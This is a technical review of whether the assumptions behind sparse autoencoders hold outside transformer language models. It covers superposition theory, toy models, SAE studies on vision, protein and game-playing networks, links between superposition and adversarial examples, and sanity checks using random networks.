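# Do the assumptions of sparse dictionary learning hold outside transformer language models?

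## What sparse dictionary learning assumes about a network

Sparse dictionary learning takes a large collection of vectors and fits a long list of directions, called the dictionary, so that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists ran it on natural images in the 1990s and found that the directions resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Since 2023 researchers have run it on the internal activity of neural networks, mostly transformer language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. They hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a closing bracket.

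Sparse dictionary learning describes a network accurately only if the network stores information in a particular way. Researchers based this assumption largely on language models. They have since applied the method to networks trained on proteins, photographs and board games, where the assumption may not hold.

### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each position in the input (a word piece, an image patch, an amino acid, a square on a board), a layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. Each number is the output of one neuron. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small language model built for research, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In a transformer, every layer takes a running vector at each position as input and adds its output to it. Dictionaries are most often trained on this vector, which is called the residual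 stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not any tool has found it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so features and neurons do not match one to one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) examines one proposed explanation, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Looking beyond individual neurons also makes sense in the residual stream because no operation there singles out individual axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged.

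### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, the task is to find the directions and, for each activation, the weights on them. Classical methods search for the best weights separately for every activation, which is too slow for the millions of activations that a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do the job in one pass. Write $h$ for an activation with $d$ entries, and $c$ for the number of directions in the dictionary. The encoder computes one weight per direction:

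$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the weights are never negative. The list $z$ of all $c$ weights is the code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_c a_c$$

The vectors $a_1, \dots, a_c$ are the atoms. The SAE learns them, and each one may or may not match a feature of the network.

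Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the weights multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most weights to zero. Counting the non-zero weights would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays flat under small changes, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights. An SAE could lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every weight and lengthening every atom to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues hold all atoms at length one. The penalty also reduces the weights of atoms that do belong in the sum, an effect called shrinkage.

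Later designs replace the penalty with other rules. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest outputs of the encoder and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a modified version of this rule to train 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 32 times as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms per input at $k$ across a batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each atom and drops any weight below it, while a Gated SAE computes whether an atom is active separately from how strongly it is active. Barez and colleagues find no variant that is best in every setting.

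### The linear representation hypothesis

All these designs assume the linear representation hypothesis, a claim about the network itself. Researchers use the name for both weaker and stronger claims. In the narrow version, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the length along that direction gives the concept's strength. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the fuller version that a dictionary needs, in which an activation is a weighted sum of unit-length directions, $h = z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_c a_c$, under three conditions.

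1. There are many more directions than dimensions: $c \gg d$.
2. The directions are nearly orthogonal: $|a_i \cdot a_j| \le \varepsilon$ for every pair, where $\varepsilon$ is small.
3. Few are active at once: at most $k$ of the weights are non-zero, with $k \ll c$.

For example, Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on an image network whose activations have 768 numbers each. Each activation may use about 8 atoms. With this limit, the SAE accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

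The first two conditions are in tension. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, so a longer list must contain some overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical result, the Welch bound, to this setting. Among $c$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by $\sqrt{(c-d)/(d(c-1))}$ or more. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, that minimum is about 0.04, which is close to orthogonal. Atoms in real dictionaries can overlap considerably more. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) calculates an overlap that a dictionary of a given size need never exceed, and finds that published SAEs for language models often exceed it.

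An ordinary SAE imposes two of the three conditions, but not near-orthogonality. The researcher chooses the number of atoms before training, and the sparsity rule fixes or controls how many are active. A dictionary of 16 million atoms is therefore not evidence that the network has 16 million features.

Treating concepts as directions is also an assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts it with methods that treat concepts as points, so that an activation is a blend of nearby points. The encoder adds a further assumption, because its form determines which regions of the activation space can activate an atom. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), an atom can respond to a single concept only if the concept occupies a region whose shape the encoder can isolate.

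### What the training objective adds

The training procedure introduces two more assumptions that are not among the three conditions. The loss is a sum with one term for each position, and no term links the code at one position to the code at the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising this loss is the same as finding the most probable codes under the prior that the code at each position is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Under this prior, the last word of a long text should also need about as many atoms as the first. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for images. Scrambling the patches of a picture after the network has computed their activations does not change the SAE's loss. Training practice makes use of the fact that order does not affect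 the loss. For example, He and colleagues shuffle their activations before training because activations from the same document closely resemble one another.

The other assumption is that the object to decompose is a vector. This holds for a transformer's residual stream, but some recurrent networks keep their memory in a matrix. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied a layer in which each word piece adds a 128-by-128 matrix, built from two vectors of 128 numbers, to such a memory. One can flatten the memory into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it. However, an atom from that dictionary may mix several of these additions, and it generally can't be built from two vectors, as it would need to be to replace a single addition.

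### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how much work the sparsity rule does. Take activations with only two numbers and three atoms of length one, pointing to 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face. The angle between any two is 120 degrees, each pair has the inner product $-\tfrac12$, and the three add up to zero:

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$$

Suppose the network produces the activation $h = a_1$. The code $(1, 0, 0)$ reconstructs it exactly. So does $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, because the extra half of each atom cancels out, and so does $(1+t,\ t,\ t)$ for every $t \ge 0$. All of these infinitely many codes have nonnegative weights and zero reconstruction error, so the activation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

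The weights in the code sum to $1 + 3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, so an L1 penalty favours using the first atom alone. Under TopK with $k = 1$, this is the only code that fits. Sparser codes also exist elsewhere in the plane, because subtracting the smallest weight from all three weights leaves a code for the same point that uses at most two atoms. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. The loss for a weight $z_1$ on the first atom is $(1 - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$, which is smallest at $z_1 = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the SAE would return 0.9 instead of the correct value, 1.

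Whether the chosen code is correct depends on which features the network was representing and how strongly. Shi and colleagues work through the favourable case, in which the network only ever represents one feature at a time. If the first feature has strength $t$, the inner products of the activation with the three atoms are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the code is exact. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the same encoder selects the right two atoms but gives each a weight of one half. If all three are present at equal strength, the activation is zero, just as it is when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same activation as the first feature alone at strength 1, so an SAE would give both the same code.

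Sparse dictionary learning forces its codes to be sparse, so a sparse code is not evidence that the network's own representation is sparse. Reconstruction error is more informative. A poor fit when each code can use only a few atoms counts against the assumption of sparsity, although a good fit does not show that the atoms are the network's features.

The ambiguity remains in larger spaces. With 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, there are at least 31,232 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum, though the ban on negative weights rules some of them out. The second condition does help. Barez and colleagues explain that classical theory guarantees the original directions can be recovered when they overlap little, but that several sparse codes can fit equally well when they overlap heavily. In the example, the overlap is one half, so the directions are far from orthogonal.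 The three conditions thus depend on one another, because a sparse code is easier to trust when the true directions are nearly orthogonal.

### The models outside the usual case

The usual case is a transformer trained to predict the next token of a text. Other networks differ in their architecture, training data, or training objective.

**State space and other recurrent language models.** Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, predicts the next token, as a transformer does. It carries information about earlier positions forward in a fixed-size state, updated at every step, instead of looking back at them with attention. Its successor Mamba-2 and the separate RWKV-7 work in broadly the same way. All three also have a residual stream, so an ordinary SAE can run on them.

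Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models from Alibaba, combines attention layers with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent layers have the matrix-shaped memory that Young studied. Transformers do not have this memory, which stores part of the model's information about earlier text.

DINOv2, a vision network from Meta, is a transformer that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a position. It learns from unlabelled images, mainly by matching its outputs across different views of the same image. Older vision networks such as Google's InceptionV1 are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. They learn from labelled photographs to name the object shown.

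**Protein and genome models.** ESM-2, also from Meta, is a transformer trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is trained to predict the next base in a DNA sequence. It has mostly convolutional layers and some attention layers, while other genome models are plain transformers.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that volunteers train on games it plays against itself. Its recent networks are transformers with one token for each of the 64 squares, and they learn to predict which moves a deeper search will prefer and who will win. The Sokoban agent comes from work at DeepMind in 2019. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network with just over a million parameters, and it learned by trial and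 error from reward alone.

| Model | Different architecture? | Different data? | Different objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, Mamba-2, RWKV-7 | Yes: recurrent state in place of attention | No: text | No: next word piece |
| Qwen3.5 | Partly: recurrent and attention layers | Little: largely text | No: next word piece |
| DINOv2 | No: transformer | Yes: images | Yes: agreement between views |
| InceptionV1 | Yes: convolutional | Yes: images | Yes: naming the object |
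| ESM-2 | No: transformer | Yes: proteins | Slightly: hidden amino acids |
| Evo 2 | Partly: convolutions and attention | Yes: DNA | No: next base |
| Leela (recent networks) | No: transformer | Yes: chess positions | Yes: preferred moves and result |
| Sokoban agent | Yes: recurrent convolutional | Yes: puzzle boards | Yes: reward |

Mamba is the best test of architecture, because it differs in little else from a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. If an assumption fails in DINOv2, attention layers cannot be the whole explanation, since transformer language models have them too. The images or the training objective are more likely causes. A failure in the Sokoban agent is much harder to interpret, because the agent differs from those language models in architecture, training data, objective and size.

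### The standing of the assumptions for language models

Even for transformer language models, researchers in 2026 treat the assumptions as working hypotheses. Barez and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions from the strong claim that all do. They find good support for the weak claim and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one. They write that superposition is "not an established fact" in large language models, partly because SAEs can produce interpretable atoms even without superposition. Shi and colleagues report a related doubt in the field about whether the assumptions are true or merely useful. The evidence is also narrow, since most of what is known about how the SAE variants behave comes from two families of models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

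## Why networks represent more features than they have dimensions

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that networks use superposition to represent more features than they have dimensions. Giving features overlapping directions makes each one harder to read, so training should produce overlap only when the extra features lower the loss by more than the overlap raises it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to inspect completely and worked out when this happens. Nothing in their model is specific to text or transformers.

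### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, which stand for the features of some imagined data. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{\top}$ reads the features back, since entry $i$ of the result is the inner product of $h$ with $W_i$. An SAE goes in the opposite direction from $W$, mapping the short vector $h$ to a long list of feature values.

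Training minimises the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance $I_i$ that the researcher sets:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

After training, the length of $W_i$ shows whether the network kept feature $i$ (length near one) or dropped it (length near zero).

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always present. When Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer in a model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network began to store extra features along shared directions, starting with the less important ones. At first it stored them in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions.

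Shi and colleagues calculate how much a network reduces its error by storing two features in opposite directions along one dimension. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ gives the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the second, unless both features equal 1. In that case $h$ is zero and both readings are 0, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature exactly and always reading the other as 0 gives an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

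The ReLU is essential to this result. The best linear readout of $h$ accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a known property from activations, could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

### Five features in two dimensions

With two dimensions and five features that are always present, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and loses the other three. When all five are equally important and each is present in 5% of inputs, the best solution is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, which gives these overlaps:

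$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31, \qquad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$$

Take directions of length one and suppose that only feature 1 is present, with strength $t$. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five readings are

$$(t,\; 0.31t,\; -0.81t,\; -0.81t,\; 0.31t)$$

The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. The two neighbours still read 0.31 of feature 1's strength, which a negative bias can remove. The bias also lowers the reading of feature 1, so the network needs longer directions to offset it. Removing the leakage completely while still returning a full-strength feature as 1 requires a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of $-0.45$. The network would then return a feature of strength 0.5 as 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 as 0. The trained networks learn a slight bias, which leaves some leakage but distorts weak features less.

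No bias can repair the readings when two features that are not neighbours occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the readings are

$$(0.19,\; 0.62,\; 0.19,\; -0.5,\; -0.5)$$

The strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. But when each feature is present in 5% of inputs, 77% of inputs contain no feature, 20% contain exactly one, and only about 2% contain more. If each feature were present in half of inputs, 81% of inputs would contain at least two, and errors of this kind would dominate.

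Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature receives:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. For the pentagon the sum is 2.5, so each feature receives two fifths of a dimension, and the five shares add up to two. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at several such fractions, including one half for opposite pairs and two thirds for triangles. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model.

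These arrangements do not meet the near-orthogonality condition. Features in an opposite pair have an overlap of $-1$, the largest possible in magnitude, and even the pentagon's smaller overlap is 0.31. When only one feature is present, a negative overlap causes no error, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative output to zero. In the larger models, features form small groups at right angles to one another, so most pairs are orthogonal but a few overlap heavily. Superposition therefore does not imply that every pair of features is nearly orthogonal, even in the model that provides the main theoretical argument for superposition.

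The data also affect which features share space. The toy model tends to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together and opposite directions for features that never do. If two features always occur together and there is room for only one, the model stores their sum. An SAE trained on such a network could recover the sum but not the two original features.

### What the theory depends on

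Superposition in the toy model requires features that are usually absent, fewer dimensions than useful features, and a nonlinearity to remove small errors. The model has no attention or sequence of positions, so the theory also predicts superposition in convolutional and recurrent networks whose data contain many rare features. It predicts no superposition where each feature can have its own dimension or where most features are active most of the time. The Sokoban agent, whose channels can be interpreted without a dictionary, may be such a case.

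Architecture can still change how many features fit in a given number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on small recurrent networks that had to repeat their input after a delay, using a state of only two numbers. With no delay, the best networks held five features in the same pentagon. They held three features at a delay of one step, two at two steps, and one at longer delays. A network with a delay must store each feature separately for every step it has been waiting, which leaves less of the state for other features. However, these results come from selected networks, and only between 8% and 54% of the trained networks showed the patterns that the researchers analysed.

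Superposition may also depend on how much compute extra neurons require. Elhage and colleagues predict less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input and so can have more neurons with little extra compute. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

In some trained networks, the shortage of dimensions is easy to see at the output. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) notes that ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Each class has its own readout direction, so some of these directions must overlap. Llama 3 8B similarly scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers.

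Nobody knows the list of features inside the network, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. If two features at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons will respond to both features even though the directions still don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also review experiments in which random initialisation put several features on the same neuron, although the networks had room for all of them. They therefore define superposition as the use of overlapping directions for features that a decoder can still recover. Testing for it in a trained network requires an estimate of the number of features.

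### Counting features with an SAE

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number from the way an SAE uses its atoms. They add up the weights on each atom over a large sample of activations and divide by the total for all atoms. This gives atom $i$ a share $p_i$ of the activity. They then compute the entropy of the shares, turn it into an effective number of features $F$, and divide by the number of neurons $N$:

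$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If $k$ atoms have equal shares, $F$ is exactly $k$. Unequal shares give a smaller number. On this measure, a layer is in superposition when $\psi$ is greater than 1. Here is the calculation for a layer of two neurons and a dictionary of four atoms:

| Shares of the four atoms | $F$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
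| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

In the last row, $\psi$ is below 1 even though four directions in a plane must overlap. The measure depends on both the number of directions and how evenly the activity is spread, and it gives rare atoms little weight. This is a problem because the toy model predicts that rare features are the most likely to share dimensions. A layer with a few common features and many rare ones could have a low $\psi$ and still contain a lot of overlap.

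To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, and fitted a 40-atom SAE to each. The SAE-based values correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights. This test favours the measure because the toy data consist of exactly the sparse, linear features that an SAE is built to find.

The measure also gives low values where the theory predicts them. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, some trained and others compiled from hand-written programs with a tool called Tracr. They compressed the residual stream into fewer and fewer dimensions, starting from 45 for the reversal program, and found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. As the width shrank, $\psi$ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and went no higher. Further compression reduced the number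 of effective features, and eventually the models stopped working.

Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks use the same features on nearly every input, so the features are not sparse. They did not vary sparsity while keeping the task the same, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The models have attention layers and still show no superposition, which suggests the data matter more than the architecture.

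Two other experiments track $F$ as training conditions change. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. Bereska and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to add numbers modulo 53, and $F$ fell sharply when it began to generalise. This fits the idea that one compact rule replaced many memorised cases, but the result comes from a single random seed. In another set of small networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced $F$ by up to half. The proposed explanation is that each feature must be copied across several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

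### Can an SAE provide independent evidence?

An SAE's mistakes carry over into any measure computed from it. Suppose two neurons carry two equally active features, so that $F = 2$ and $\psi = 1$. If the SAE splits one of the features into two atoms, the shares become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then $F$ rises to 2.83 and $\psi$ to 1.41, although the network has not changed.

Bereska and colleagues observed this inflation in a network with 64 hidden neurons. With a weak L1 penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary. It levelled off at penalties of 0.1 or more, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the atoms altogether. $F$ therefore depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings and not reading $F$ as a literal count of features.

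The reversal and sorting results are more convincing than most. Those SAEs had 100 atoms, so they could have given a value far above 12. The models also began to fail at about the width that $F$ indicated, and measuring their accuracy does not require an SAE. A value of $\psi$ above 1 in a large trained network usually has no such independent check. Researchers can also fit dictionaries to untrained networks, so a large number of active atoms may not reflect anything the network has learned.

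### Convolutional networks

InceptionV1 allows a different kind of check because researchers had catalogued many of its neurons individually before they had SAEs. The curve detectors are among the best understood, and each responds to a curve at a particular orientation. Some orientations had no corresponding neuron, and the network also had polysemantic neurons that nobody could explain.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers. A convolutional layer outputs a list of channel values at each position in a grid, and the SAE treats each list as one activation. Gorton tested the SAEs' atoms on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some atoms matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect.

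The new detectors show that several neurons together can represent a property that no single neuron represents clearly. They are weaker evidence that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, because orientation varies continuously and an atom between two known detectors may be a blend of its neighbours rather than a separate feature.

Another example is a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton found that it contributes mainly to three atoms, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined atom was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. In these, the peak activation of the combined atom fell and those of the two single-orientation atoms rose. This would be expected if two features share the neuron, but it also means that how cleanly an SAE separates them depends on the penalty.

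Gorton describes the paper as an early report. It presents examples that Gorton believes are representative but does not try to prove the pattern systematically. It also does not estimate what fraction of the atoms are interpretable or how many features a layer contains.

Features in InceptionV1 can also be spread across the parallel branches that make up many of its layers. These branches have filters of different sizes, and their outputs are joined at the end of the layer. Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter. In an SAE trained on one whole layer, however, many atoms were spread across branches. Even the atom most concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. An SAE trained on one branch will therefore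 miss part of many features.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) followed this up in five later layers. Each SAE covered a whole layer, used TopK with 32 active atoms, and had 16 times as many atoms as the layer had channels. In four of the five layers, the atoms concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to respond to animals, such as particular dog breeds or animals facing left or right. In one layer, colour atoms drew heavily on a branch with 1×1 filters. Bozoukov also relies on examples and does not classify all the atoms.

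Both studies favoured positions with strong activations, because most positions in an image show background and produce weak ones. This saves computing time, but as a result the dictionaries describe the busiest parts of images best and are a poor guide to how sparse the features are across whole images.

Bereska and colleagues extended their measure to small convolutional networks and ResNet-18 by counting effective features across channels and treating each position as a separate sample. They report changes relative to an ordinarily trained network, so the results do not show that $\psi$ exceeds 1 in these networks. The results are relevant to a dispute about one possible consequence of superposition.

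### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as one cause. When features in the toy model overlap, the reading of feature 1 also depends slightly on many other features. This matters little on ordinary inputs, where few of those features are present, but an attacker can change all of them slightly at once so that the small effects add up.

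When features don't overlap, an attacker who changes the input by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can shift a feature's reading by up to $\epsilon$. In the pentagon, the same attacker can shift it by up to $\sqrt{2.5}\,\epsilon$, or about $1.6\,\epsilon$. Both figures ignore the bias and the ReLU. In the larger toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples in general. In their toy models, which had 100 features in 20 dimensions, making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability to attack. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones, reduced both.

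For a real network, they used ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They had no way to count features, so they measured how well an SAE reconstructed the activations with a fixed number of active atoms. The error was smaller for more robust networks. Attacked images also activated more atoms than clean ones. In the last stage, attacked images activated an average of 351 atoms under the stronger attack, compared with 126 for clean images.

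Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say that they know of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

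Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with $F$ and found no uniform reduction. In networks trained to tell apart two classes of simple images, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. The gain disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

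They conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one with little capacity must lose some. Some results do not fit this rule. For example, two-class networks occasionally had fewer effective features than three-class ones. Still, the rule might reconcile the two studies. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so adversarial training on it should reduce the number of features, in line with Gorton and Lewis. However, the studies used different SAEs and measures, and only a comparison with one method on both datasets could settle whether the rule explains their results.

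Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of SAE quality by reading the class directions directly from the weights of a network's final layer. In small synthetic networks, they calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between these directions. Attacks found by an ordinary search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated attack, compared with about zero for random changes. When independently trained networks had similar arrangements of directions, attacks on one worked on another up to 98% of the time. In a control reported by Shi and colleagues, with as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

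Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with an artificially narrow layer before the output. As they narrowed the layer, the pattern of successful attacks followed the overlaps more closely. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. We therefore can't use vulnerability to attack to measure superposition in an unfamiliar architecture.

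## What a successful dictionary does and does not prove

Researchers usually accept a dictionary when it reconstructs the activations accurately and when people can say what its atoms respond to. If a network stores its features as sparse sums of directions, a good SAE should pass both tests. But SAEs can also pass or nearly pass them when the network has random weights or when much of the SAE is random.

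### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a useful null model because it has no learned features for a method to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three random versions of the models. The first was the model before training. The second had every weight redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was redrawn the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. As a further control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector at every position, so that no token had a consistent representation.

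To score readability, a language model described each atom from examples of text that activated it, then judged from the description alone whether marked tokens in other texts activated the atom. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and random versions were also often similar in reconstruction. But the random versions scored lower in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work had used the same kind of score to distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

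The entropy of each atom's activity across different tokens was the one measure Heap and colleagues found that did separate trained models from random ones. This entropy is zero if an atom responds to a single token. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models, where most atoms responded to only one or a few tokens. Such atoms are easy to describe accurately. High entropy alone does not show that atoms reflect learned features, because the control with random inputs had the highest entropy.

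Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The data may already have a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or a random network may amplify or even create such structure. They use toy models to show that both are plausible, but leave open which one applies to Pythia. The first explanation requires very little of the network. Even random embeddings give each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens its own direction, and exactly one token is present at each position, which is close to the ideal case for a sparse dictionary.

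If the structure comes from the data, the result of this control should change with the data. In earlier work on chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way a particular word is. We therefore cannot use a result from text to predict how well an SAE would do on an untrained vision or protein model.

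### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them for each activation. Each SAE had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active atoms, so its dictionary size and sparsity matched those of the data.

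When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs failed in the same way. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that the first part of its dictionary can also reconstruct activations alone. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

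TopK's success in the first version shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features. The other designs reached a fairly good fit without using that information. The test is demanding, however. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so the other 19 active features disturb the reading of any one feature by about $\sqrt{19/100} \approx 0.44$ of its strength. The same estimate for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2-2B is 0.26, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

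### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary SAEs, with 73,728 atoms, to three baselines in which part of the SAE stays random:

- The Frozen Decoder has random atoms that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each atom is active.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random atoms, but each may move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
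- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each atom. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the atoms.

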